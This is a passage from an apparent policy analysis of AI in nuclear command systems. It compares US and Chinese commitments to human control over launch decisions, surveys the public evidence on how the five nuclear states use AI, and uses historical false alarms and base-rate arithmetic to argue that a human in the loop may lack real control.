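Each government published its own account of the meeting. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) gives the nuclear commitment its own sentence, between one about AI safety and one about military AI. That sentence doesn't mention AI, so it could apply to any machine. The Chinese account, by Han and Yang of the state news agency Xinhua, puts the same commitment at the end of a long sentence about AI governance. A Chinese official could therefore argue that the commitment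 covers only AI, not older automation that follows fixed rules.

The Chinese clause, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, is also ambiguous. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, or that the two sides should uphold a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons. The second meaning is broader, because "use" could include carrying out the order. China's English version, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), on the website of China's Ministry of Commerce, supports the first meaning. It reports that the leaders "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision".

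Both Chinese versions omit two points from the White House account. In that account, the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve their safety, and stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The second omission is odd because China had used almost the same words in a 2021 position paper. China may have objected to presenting the wording as agreed with the United States, or Xinhua may simply have shortened the account.

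### How American officials described the deal

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, for two reasons. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing to it would mean taking a different position from Russia. American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva earlier in 2024 to discuss AI risks, without significant results.

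On the day of the agreement, Sullivan called it the first such statement by the two countries but said he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, according to a White House transcript. He was concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. He did not predict further steps, and he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would keep to the agreement. This is only the American account, and Sullivan had an interest in presenting the result as an achievement.

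Two months before Lima, China had declined to endorse the text of a summit on military AI in Seoul. Britain and France endorsed the text, which is non-binding and repeats the joint paper's wording on nuclear weapons. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), makes the text sound stricter than it was. When a reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position since Seoul, he referred the question to the Chinese.

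China may have objected to the words "informing and executing", which do not appear in the Lima sentence, to the forum, or to both. In its 2025 white paper, China rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules" written by groups of countries and wants the United Nations to lead instead. The public evidence fits either explanation. But if the forum were the only problem, China could have promised human control over informing and executing in a document of its own, and none of its published statements discussed here does so.

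### Responsibility and authorisation

China's fuller statement is in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office. It was the government's first white paper on the subject since 2005, according to *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* (Rust, 2025). In the section on military AI, China calls it essential that humans bear "ultimate responsibility" and says it wants human control over "all relevant weapons systems" to prevent "unauthorized actions".

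Requiring a person to authorise a launch gives that person the chance to refuse beforehand, whereas responsibility can be assigned after something has gone wrong. If a faulty warning program caused a launch, a military court could later convict the general who approved the program, but this would not prevent the strike.

An officer who expects to answer for a machine's mistakes still has a reason to test it properly. This incentive works reasonably well for a drone that flies every week, because investigators can learn from small errors and punish carelessness, but it works badly for nuclear weapons, where the first serious error might kill the people who would investigate it. It also does little to restrain China's top leaders, because no independent Chinese court or elected parliament could hold them to account.

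China might mean that humans must remain in charge throughout, with the clause about human control explaining how. The Chinese term suggests this more generous reading. *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, China's submission to the United Nations on military AI, calls humans the 最终责任主体, roughly "the party finally responsible". The word 责任 can mean a duty as well as liability for the result.

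That clause applies only to "unauthorized" actions, such as a launch by a crew without orders or one caused by a program that has malfunctioned or been hacked by an enemy. It doesn't cover a launch that the Chinese leadership orders because of a false warning, since that launch is authorised. The promise of "persistent positive control" in the 2022 joint paper has the same gap.

It is also unclear whether the "relevant" systems include nuclear missiles. China discusses nuclear weapons and military AI in separate chapters of the white paper and mentions neither subject in its discussion of the other. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, sees this as a return to the broader wording China used before Lima, and thinks it suggests that China's posture is ambiguous and could change. China has not withdrawn the Lima promise, and leaving it out is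 weak evidence of a change in policy, although a white paper on both subjects was an obvious place to repeat it.

The table compares the main Chinese texts.

| Text | What humans must do | What they must control |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper, December 2021 | Control the systems and be able to suspend them at any time | "Relevant weapon systems" |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Keep control | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
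| Submission under a 2024 UN resolution | Bear final responsibility and keep control | Relevant weapon systems |
| White paper, November 2025 | Take ultimate responsibility and prevent unauthorised actions | "All relevant weapons systems" |

The 2021 paper mentions the ability to suspend a weapon at any time, but the corresponding passage of the white paper does not. In September 2026, after Xi met Donald Trump, China used even broader language, affirming that AI "must be kept under human control" (quoted in War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026).

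### What China would ban

China has explained its view of human control in more detail in the UN talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Saalman reports that in 2024 China wanted to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons through a legal instrument and to adopt measures to reduce the risks of "acceptable" ones.

In a 2022 working paper for the talks, China listed five basic characteristics of an unacceptable system:

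1. It is lethal.
2. It operates without human intervention or control during the whole of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, regardless of the conditions or the target.
5. It learns by itself and can expand its abilities beyond what humans expected.

The list seems to cover only weapons with all five characteristics, which hardly any military would want to build. Adding a stop button to a weapon, or preventing it from learning in use, would then be enough to keep it off the list. An acceptable system may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time. "Human control" appears to include supervision by a human "on the loop", which is less than the American requirement of a human "in the loop" for nuclear decisions.

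China was writing about weapons in general, so its diplomats may expect more human control over a nuclear launch. But they have not published a stricter definition, and Saalman finds it still unclear what China means by "human control".

Other governments disagree about the term too. The Tsinghua University report *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治* (Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su, 2023) traces the dispute to different views of the technical, operational and decision-making parts of control. It describes a coalition of developed countries led by the United States and an opposing coalition of thirteen developing countries.

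Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has urged China and the United States to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that neither can use the term to justify a different degree of autonomy. He made the proposal in an unofficial dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, and neither government has endorsed it.

### The Central Military Commission

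China's nuclear forces take their orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and through which the Communist Party controls the armed forces. In the white paper, China calls nuclear command "highly centralized" and promises the "strictest and most accurate compliance" with the commission's orders. This arrangement protects party control against disobedient commanders, much as political control guards against them in Britain and France.

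China names the Central Military Commission as the body that decides on nuclear use, whereas the United States names the president. Under the Chinese constitution, the chairman has overall responsibility for the commission's work, which suggests that Xi Jinping could decide alone. The published texts don't specify whether he would have to consult the other members, or who would decide if he were dead. "Human control" could therefore mean control by one man or by a small committee. A committee might be more likely to question a false alarm, but it would need more time.

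Most of what outsiders know about the rest of the chain comes from secondary sources. Saalman cites a report prepared for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American military research centre. The report concluded that nuclear orders would most likely go straight from the commission to the launch units, bypassing the regional commands that run conventional campaigns. This would make orders faster and harder to intercept, but leave fewer people who might notice a mistake. The report also describes command posts underground, on vehicles and in aircraft.

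### No first use and early warning

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 that it will not use nuclear weapons first. It repeats in the white paper that the promise applies "at any time and under any circumstances". None of the other four states makes such an unconditional promise.

For decades China's forces seemed consistent with human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had a small arsenal and was widely believed to store most warheads apart from their missiles. Its leaders expected to absorb an attack and retaliate later, so they had little need to decide within minutes.

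China may be moving towards "early-warning counterstrike", its version of launch on warning. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese armed forces describe such a move and cite new missile silos, early-warning satellites and exercises as evidence. The Pentagon publishes little of the underlying intelligence, however, and has an interest in drawing attention to the threat.

In the white paper, China confirms only that it is improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". Launching on warning would require both. But early warning also gives a country time to move mobile missiles out of danger, and rapid response could mean retaliating soon after the first explosion. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that China's reasons for expanding its nuclear forces remain uncertain.

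If China adopts early-warning counterstrike, its leaders will face much the same half-hour timeline as an American president, or a shorter one if the missile comes from a submarine in the western Pacific.

Chinese military writers have argued that launching on warning is compatible with no first use because the enemy has already fired. In the white paper, China bases its defence policy on "striking only after being attacked". Most people would accept that the attack has begun if the enemy's missiles are on their way. But if the warning is false, China would be the first to use nuclear weapons, even though its leaders believed they were retaliating.

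### Does no first use make the problem less pressing?

China has a serious argument that its no-first-use policy helps keep nuclear decisions under human control. A state that never plans to strike first does not need software to find a good moment to do so. Its only nuclear decision is whether and how to retaliate, and it can wait for proof of an attack before deciding. A nuclear explosion is much better evidence than a satellite reading, whether a person or a machine interprets the reading. If every nuclear state adopted the policy and believed the others had too, leaders would also have less reason to trust an alarm.

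In the white paper, China argues that nuclear forces and policies differ too much for any measure to reduce risk everywhere, and that other states should begin by giving up first use. On this view, the underlying danger comes from American, Russian, British and French plans that allow a first strike, and a promise about AI in early warning would not remove it. In July 2024 China again proposed a treaty or a political statement on mutual no first use.

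The argument depends on the state waiting for an explosion before it retaliates, which protects it well against a false report from a machine-learning model. Once the state prepares to fire on warning, that report becomes its evidence of an attack. The report's accuracy then matters more under no first use, because the policy permits nuclear retaliation only in response to a nuclear attack but does not help the leader determine whether one has occurred.

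AI might also make waiting seem too dangerous. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, as summarised by Saalman, warns that American AI could find China's mobile missile launchers and weaken its ability to retaliate, which could increase the pressure to strike early. The report also suggests remedies, such as stronger silos and deceiving the enemy's sensors. These would support the Chinese argument better than faster warning would, because China doesn't have to launch its missiles before an attack arrives if they can survive it.

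Nobody can verify no first use by inspecting a missile, because it is a statement of intent. China regards openness about intentions and policies as more useful at present than openness about forces, so other states are unlikely to learn whether it would wait for an explosion before launching. Rust expected the white paper to disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal. If China would wait, no first use probably protects against a faulty warning model better than anything the other four states have promised about AI, but otherwise it offers little protection.

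### The Chinese promises in the four test cases

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it allows an AI model to report an attack directly to the leadership. The white paper's clause on weapon systems would probably not apply to satellites, radars and the software that analyses their data. China's safeguard is therefore its willingness to wait before retaliating, which an early-warning counterstrike would remove.

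China has promised human control over the choice among nuclear options, but not over which options the leadership is shown. Its no-first-use policy rules out any plan for a first strike, but the leadership would still have to decide how soon to retaliate, against which targets and with how many missiles. An AI model could rank the plans for retaliation and leave some out. Having several commission members make the decision would help little if they all saw the same list.

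China's statements do not clearly rule out a machine that launches nuclear weapons on an order given in advance. If it fired only after Beijing had been destroyed, it could comply with no first use. If the Central Military Commission had approved the rule, the launch would be authorised, and a machine would follow the commission's orders more strictly than any officer. The best objection is that Xi and Biden promised to "maintain" human control over the decision, and nobody would have that control once the people who approved the rule were dead. But the promise doesn't specify when a human has to decide. Under China's 2022 working paper, the machine would probably not count as "unacceptable", because it could have a fixed target list and no ability to learn. It might not count as "acceptable" either, because there may be nobody left to suspend it.

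China's wording is more useful in the retargeting case, even though the Lima statement doesn't mention execution. If nuclear missiles count as "relevant" systems, adding a target the commission had not approved would be the kind of unauthorised action by software that the white paper is meant to prevent. It would also break the rule of strict compliance with the commission's orders. The question has some practical importance because China agreed with Russia in 1994 and with the United States in 1998 that they would not aim their nuclear weapons at each other. If China keeps to those agreements, its crews or their software would have to load targets before a strike on either country. The software's choice of new targets would still be authorised if the commission had given it permission to choose them.

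## How far each state relies on AI in its nuclear command systems

According to Saltini, all five states already have some AI in their nuclear command systems, but it has little in common with today's leading models. It is much harder to find out whether any of them uses more advanced AI. None of the official statements described below confirms that a state uses machine learning or a language model to detect an attack, rank strike plans or send a launch order. The states may have chosen not to use AI for these tasks, or they may not have disclosed that they do.

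### What the public evidence covers

SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm research institute, points out that every nuclear-armed state is modernising its nuclear forces and investing in military AI to make decisions better and faster. The evidence that the AI investment contributes to the nuclear modernisation is uneven.

The table sorts that evidence by function and gives it one of three grades. "Official" means that a government has described its own systems or plans. "Procurement" means a contract or budget record, which shows that an armed force paid for something but not that it works or that the nuclear forces use it. "Inference" covers outside experts' judgements, press reports and technical papers. Technical papers are included because someone has to infer from them that the research reached a weapon. "Unknown" means that there is no definite public evidence, though the state may still have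 such a system.

| Function | United States | China | Russia | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Fixed-rule programs in use (inference); machine learning probably under study (inference) | Machine learning in development (inference) | Cold War automation (inference); newer AI unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Intelligence analysis | In use for conventional war (inference); nuclear use unknown | Tools ordered in 2020 (procurement); nuclear use unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
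| Planning and options | In development (official) | War-gaming tools in development (inference); nuclear use unknown | Unknown | Hoped for in 2022 (official); use unknown | Unknown |
| Communications and cyber defence | Cyber defence of NC3 in development (inference) | Cyber-warning platform ordered in 2020 (procurement); nuclear use unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delivery systems | In use for bomber maintenance (official); none reported in the missiles | Possible in missiles and bombers (inference) | Autonomous underwater vehicle in testing (official); type of software unknown | Unknown | Image processing on nuclear-capable aircraft (inference) |

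The American column is the fullest partly because the United States publishes the most. Saalman, who compared China, India and the United States for SIPRI, ranks China "a distant second" in official information about AI and nuclear weapons. The blank entries for Britain and France are therefore not evidence that those countries limit their use of AI.

### The United States: integral to the mission, but on the back seat

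In its March 2026 posture statement to Congress, Strategic Command called AI and machine learning integral to its mission. The command also plans long-range conventional strikes and coordinates military use of the radio spectrum, so AI could be integral to its work without being used in the launch process. Commands also use posture statements to argue for funding, which gives them a reason to present themselves as modern.

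A year earlier, the command's previous head, General Anthony Cotton, said in testimony quoted by Saalman that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and needed more data scientists. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". If there was still a gap to bridge, the command had probably not put much machine learning into NC3.

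Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, didn't mention AI when Senator Deb Fischer asked him on 26 March 2026 how to strengthen the modernisation of NC3, according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Space Command* (2026). He described an "analytic model" that helps the Pentagon choose what to invest in, but such a model need not use AI. He named cyberattack as the leading threat and mentioned an arrangement with the University of Nebraska that lets the command look at smaller companies' technology for NC3.

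He told another senator that the command needed to be able to notice when a sophisticated intruder changes the traffic patterns on a network, which suggests one way AI might be used. Machine learning is well suited to that task, and a false alarm would send a technician to check a server without involving the president.

Correll's later speeches add little. In Omaha he listed integrating AI and autonomous systems and modernising NC3 as separate tasks, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. In Tampa he warned that adversaries could use frontier AI in ways that "compress decision timelines and increase escalation risks", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says* (2026), but that remark did not address what his own command had installed.

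Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the first Directive 3000.09, and his fellow analyst Michael Depp were more sceptical. They told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. They said the department was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence and planning in the war with Iran. But they said work on AI for nuclear systems was continuing, and gave the cyber defence of NC3 as an example.

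The two accounts are compatible. Strategic Command may rely on AI for analysis and office work, as the rest of the department does, while the systems that carry warnings and launch orders change slowly. Scharre and Depp are outsiders and may not know about secret programmes, but their view fits what other specialists reported the year before.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of thirty officials, academics and other experts held in Washington in February 2025. According to the summary, the United States uses rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces, for example to combine data from several command centres for early warning. It was probably also exploring machine learning, but the participants could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, which produces text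 or images.

One practical reason for the slow pace, the participants said, is that much of the American system is too old to run modern AI. NC3 modernisation was still at an early stage, so the government had time to decide where AI belonged before engineers finalised the designs. But the participants knew of no official guidance or measurements for judging a proposal to add AI. The October 2024 ban on removing the human from the loop didn't help officials choose between systems that both complied with it. Nor had anyone compared AI with other ways of giving a president more time, such as changing doctrine.

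The participants worried least about maintenance and logistics, and the best-documented American uses are in these areas. Saalman reports that the Air Force has used drones to inspect the surface of B-52 bombers. The agency that looks after US warheads published an AI strategy in 2024 that covers designing parts, checking their manufacture and monitoring the stockpile. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at the national laboratories would use its models, including for work on nuclear weapons security. A mistake in this work could make a warhead less reliable, but it would not cause a false warning of a missile attack.

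Some of Saalman's other American examples are weaker. She counts a portable communications unit for the B-52 as an AI application, but describes it only as a hardened mobile network with cloud computing and a satellite link. She also cites an undated Air Force list of systems with "potential" for AI, including radio receivers and the president's conference line, but the list doesn't show that these systems use AI. She found no explicit mention of AI on the submarine-launched Trident missile, and describes the land-based Minuteman III missile as unable to learn or adapt.

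### China: more contracts than confirmed nuclear uses

Saalman had few official documents on China. She picked out the weapons and sensors with the strongest potential for AI, then looked for signs of it in technical papers, press reports and company material. This method is good for finding where AI might appear but less good for showing what China has deployed, because the sources often use similar language for what a missile could gain from AI and what it already has.

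In her summary, she lists the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, among the systems into which China "has integrated" AI. But in the detailed chapter, she writes only that AI "would" improve the missile's ability to hit moving ships. Two bombers "may" have some AI to help their crews make decisions, and Chinese discussions of AI don't mention the country's submarine-launched missiles.

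The procurement evidence is firmer, but it is old and mostly not about nuclear forces. Much of it comes from a 2021 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which examined contracts from 2020. China's Strategic Support Force, then responsible for space and cyber operations, ordered an AI platform to detect cyber threats, a system for analysing geographical data and another for processing text in several languages. The army gave a contract to 4Paradigm, a company that sells automated machine learning for decision-making.

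Saalman does not name the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, among the buyers. China dissolved the Strategic Support Force in 2024, so it is unclear who now uses what that force bought. The contracts show that the Chinese armed forces wanted AI for intelligence and cyber defence six years ago, but not that any of it reached a nuclear command post.

Chinese AI research comes closest to NC3 in early warning. In 2015 a state-owned missile manufacturer began working on deep learning, a form of machine learning, to recognise targets and combine data from several radars. The Chinese air force's early-warning academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles, which can turn in flight. Both projects resemble the software in the warning case. China is also thought to be building new long-range radars and early-warning satellites. Saalman expects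 that AI would help staff sift their data but does not claim that it already does.

In 2022, a Chinese commercial satellite equipped with AI reportedly identified small objects in images with 95% precision. If "precision" has its technical meaning, one in twenty of its identifications was wrong. That error rate would be too high for a leader deciding whether missiles are on their way, though an analyst looking for ships could manage it by checking each image.

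So far, language models appear to be used further from the launch decision. Military researchers connected an experimental system to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach it about unpredictable human enemies. The armed forces also use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat support, according to press reports that Saalman cites. A Chinese company also sells them an AI war-gaming simulator. Such a simulator could one day help rank nuclear options, but its reported purpose is training.

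### Russia's underwater vehicle

The evidence for Russia's current use of AI is even thinner, and Saalman did not study Russia. Saltini found that Russia associates progress in AI with its global standing and sovereignty, but this finding describes an ambition and does not identify a system. Soviet designers' descriptions of Perimeter show that Russia inherited automation, but not that it has added machine learning. Nearly every Russian cell in the table is therefore "unknown".

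The exception is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to cross an ocean. Vladimir Putin unveiled it in 2018 and said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it with its nuclear power unit running. At the March 2026 hearing, Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said that Russia already "stocks" autonomous torpedoes of this kind. A senator's opening remarks are weak evidence that a weapon has entered service, and Putin had announced only a test.

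Nobody can reliably recall Poseidon or a ballistic missile after launch. A missile lands within about half an hour, and gravity determines most of its path. Poseidon's real speed is secret, but at 100 kilometres an hour it would need more than three days to cross 8,000 kilometres of ocean. During that time it would have to navigate, avoid the seabed and perhaps evade pursuers.

Controllers would struggle to supervise the weapon on its way to the target. Ordinary radio signals barely penetrate seawater, and the very-low-frequency transmitters that navies use to reach submarines can send only short messages to a limited depth. A person could be in the loop for the launch, but probably nobody would be on the loop for most of the journey. Russia might have no reliable way to order the weapon to stop if the two sides agreed a ceasefire on the second day of the journey.

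None of this requires advanced AI. Engineers could program a fixed route and a few rules for avoiding obstacles, as they have long done for torpedoes and cruise missiles. Russia may also have given Poseidon more freedom than that, or a way to receive an order to stop. The word "autonomous" in an American speech does not establish how much freedom Poseidon has or whether it can receive such an order.

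### Britain and France: very little to go on

Neither Britain nor France has published anything comparable to the American testimony. The British statements mention research into AI's risks and better modelling for decision-makers, but do not identify a program in use.

Britain's dependence on the United States suggests a little more about its reliance on AI. British submarines carry the same Trident missile as American ones, and no AI has been reported on it. Britain also receives warnings from American satellites and operates a radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire that is part of the American early-warning network. If American programs combine the data before Britain sees it, a British prime minister already relies on software that Britain does not control. How much processing happens before the warning reaches London is not public.

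France has its own nuclear missiles and wants independence in AI as well, according to Saltini. This goal makes France less likely to put an American or Chinese model into its command system, but does not indicate whether it would use a French one.

Saalman's only French examples come from her discussion of aircraft that India bought. The French company Thales makes a processor for the Rafale fighter that reportedly analyses aerial images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. French Rafales can carry nuclear missiles, so this counts as AI on a delivery aircraft, but its reported purpose is reconnaissance. She also mentions AI in upgraded French Mirage fighters. France retired its last nuclear-armed Mirages in 2018, so that upgrade does not directly involve nuclear weapons.

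### What experts in the five countries thought in 2023

Saltini led a project for the European Leadership Network, a London-based research group, that asked experts how their countries viewed AI in nuclear decisions. The US State Department paid for it, and the results appeared in November 2023.

The network first commissioned surveys of the literature from China, France, Russia and Britain, because published research already covered the United States in some depth. The survey writers presented their findings at a workshop. A second workshop brought together analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from private companies, including experts from all five states. They worked through two fictional crises in which one side believed its adversary had put AI into NC3 or was using AI tools.

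The project found that all five states saw value in AI for understanding a situation, detecting threats early and supporting decisions. All five also stressed human oversight and accepted the idea of a human in the loop, though Saltini could not tell how far they meant the same thing by it. She found that they wanted different things from military AI. The United States wanted to keep its technological lead, and China was pursuing "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI plays a part at every level. France cared more about not depending on others.

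Experts disagreed about deep learning, and not simply along national lines. Some thought it too unpredictable and too hard to interpret for any safety-critical system. Others believed that faster analysis and better predictions could justify its use, despite substantial risks. Saltini largely sided with the cautious group and recommended that the five states quickly agree to a moratorium on putting high-risk models into NC3. She also proposed a scoring system to decide which models counted as high-risk.

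The study is better evidence of opinion than of practice. Experts who attend international workshops on nuclear risk may be more cautious than the engineers and officers who build the systems, and the participants could not have revealed secret programmes even if they knew of them. Saltini found that the debate about generative AI in defence did not refer to nuclear weapons, and rightly did not treat this as evidence either way. Her technical judgements also concern the models of 2023, and later models are far more capable, but the people who argued for caution were worried about opacity and hacking as well as wrong answers.

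### Why the five might differ

Saltini attributes the differences to nuclear doctrine, military culture, civil-military relations and ethics. Other possible explanations are the size of the arsenal, the time available after a warning and the fear of losing the arsenal in a first strike. Nobody can test these explanations properly without knowing how much AI each state really uses, but they can be compared with the few known facts, including those about older automation.

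Warning time best explains the older automation. The United States and the Soviet Union were the two countries that automated early warning during the Cold War, and the United States and Russia now hold nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* (2026). Those warheads make up more than half of the about 4,012 that Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, count as deployed worldwide.

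The pressure to automate comes from short warning combined with missiles that a first strike could destroy, not from short warning alone. Britain would have even less time, but its submarines can wait to retaliate. If this is right, China's interest in AI for early warning should grow as it fills its new silos. SIPRI already thinks that China may sometimes keep a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime.

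Arsenal size is a weaker explanation. A large arsenal gives planners more combinations of weapons and targets to work through, which is a reason to use computers but not necessarily machine learning. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles and bombers now that the New START treaty has expired. Its planners would then have more work, but fixed-rule programs have handled this kind of work for decades.

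How much a state relies on AI may depend more on the age of its command system than on the number of its weapons. The United States has hundreds of old systems to replace before it can add much AI. China is building much of its early-warning network now and could design AI into it from the start. That would make AI technically easier for China to adopt, but it does not show that China has done so.

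China's no-first-use doctrine should make faster warning less useful, but China is improving its warning systems anyway. At most, the doctrine may affect how much a leader relies on the warnings they produce.

A leader's trust in officers could affect reliance on AI in either direction. A leader who fears disobedience might prefer a machine that always carries out its orders, while one who trusts a submarine commander with a sealed letter has less need of it. But a leader who worries about losing control might also distrust software that nobody can fully explain. At a Washington workshop run by the Federation of American Scientists, participants disagreed even about their own country. Some expected older national leaders to be wary of AI, while others said leaders are often keener on it than the people below them. Given this disagreement, trust in officers is a weak explanation for how far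 all five states rely on AI.

The fear of a disarming strike has the clearest support in expert writing. The Tsinghua researchers who feared for China's mobile launchers in 2018 also argued, in Saalman's summary, that AI could upset deterrence just by making retaliation less certain, even if it could not find every missile. They warned that the resulting arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI.

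But the same fear can also lead experts to propose making weapons harder to destroy, rather than automating the decision to fire them. The Tsinghua researchers suggested stronger silos and deception. An American study published by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 2024 similarly warned that AI and better sensors might expose US missile submarines, and proposed exploring land-based missiles that can move by road.

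Saltini warns that fear of falling behind could lead the five states to adopt AI systems before anyone has shown they are reliable, even if their leaders understand the danger. Participants in the Washington workshop added that a state might assume the worst about an enemy's command system, for example that it launches automatically on a warning. If a state keeps its limited use of AI secret, its rivals could respond to that assumption by using more AI themselves.

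## Why a person in the loop may not be in control

Lin describes an extreme version of the warning case, in which software does everything from reading the satellites and radars to sending the national leader a confident recommendation. A human is technically in the loop, but knows nothing about the supposed attack except what the software reported. His example supports a more general argument:

1. A person controls the decision to launch only if they have sound information, enough time, the competence to judge the information and a real power to refuse.
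2. Software at an earlier step can take away any of these four things.
3. The person can still give the order after losing them.
4. A state can therefore keep its promise that a human will decide and still leave that human without control.

One objection is that this standard is too high. Presidents have relied for decades on satellites and computer programs they could not check, with only minutes to decide. If they never had control in this sense, using AI would not cause them to lose it.

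No leader has ever fully met the standard, as the objection says, but control comes in degrees, so the four conditions are still useful for comparing command systems. An AI program that gave a leader better information and more time would increase human control by this standard. Judging whether a particular program would do so requires evidence on each condition.

### Information: the false alarms of 1979 and 1983

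On 9 November 1979, computers at the warning command NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training tape into a computer in live use. By the usual account, officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, learned that the stations had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

Lin thinks that an AI system responsible for combining all the warning data would "almost certainly" have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the data that a real attack would produce. In his view, only someone who could look beyond the data would have recognised the mistake. But that depends on where the AI gets its data. The officers found the error by checking with the stations instead of relying on the computer. An AI system connected directly to the stations might have noticed the same mismatch, but one that received its data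 from the affected computer could not have.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews, he explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

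Petrov's account has become a standard argument for keeping humans involved, but it rests largely on his own memory, and he had no authority to launch anything. His main reason for doubting the alarm, that it showed so few missiles, could have been wrong, since an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. He had knowledge from outside the satellite data about how an enemy would probably attack and how far to trust his own equipment. A programmer could have written a rule to discount small attacks, but only after foreseeing the problem.

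Supporters of AI can reply that a better program might have recognised the sunlight and never raised the alarm. People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. The nuclear alarms we know about all ended well, but they are a biased sample of how people handle bad warnings, because a false alarm that led to war might have left nobody to study it.

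The two alarms show why a person needs a source of information that the machine cannot corrupt. This may be harder to arrange than it sounds, because AI outside the nuclear command system could also affect that information. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, warns about adjacent systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional command networks, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He explains that errors could spread from these systems to nuclear decision-makers who don't know that AI has shaped what they are reading. A leader who used an intelligence report to check the warning system might be relying on output from the same software.

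### Why a second alarm may add nothing

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on having separate sources. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 1,000,000, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000.

In 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks. The system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms would be real, so a leader who received one should put the chance of an attack at about 1%. Although the system is rarely wrong on any given day, almost all its alarms are false because attacks are much rarer than errors.

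A second system that is just as accurate, but uses a different kind of sensor and fails for different reasons, would confirm 98 of the 99 real alarms and only one of the 10,000 false ones. When both systems report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 99%. This is why the United States checks infrared satellites against radar. However, a leader who always waited for both alarms would miss slightly more attacks, about 2% instead of 1%.

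If one AI model processes the data for both systems, a fault in the model can trigger both alarms. In the worst case, the second alarm always repeats the first, so the chance of an attack is still about 1%. The leader would see two alarms and might reasonably assume they were independent.

| What the leader receives | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One alarm | About 1% |
| Two alarms from independent systems | About 99% |
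| Two alarms, where 1 in 100 false alarms comes from a shared fault | About 49% |
| Two alarms from one model | About 1% |
| Two alarms from one model with a tenth as many false alarms | About 9% |

Even a small overlap in what causes the two systems to fail makes the second check much less effective. If one in a hundred false alarms came from a fault that affected both systems, about 100 false alarms would get past the second check instead of one. When both systems reported an attack, the leader would then face roughly even odds that it was real.

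The last row of the table shows why a more accurate model may not improve the system. Suppose the military replaces two separate programs with one model that gives a tenth as many false alarms. The chance that a single alarm is real rises from 1% to 9%, but the chance that a double alarm is real falls from 99% to 9%. To benefit from the better model, the military would have to use it for one system and keep the other separate.

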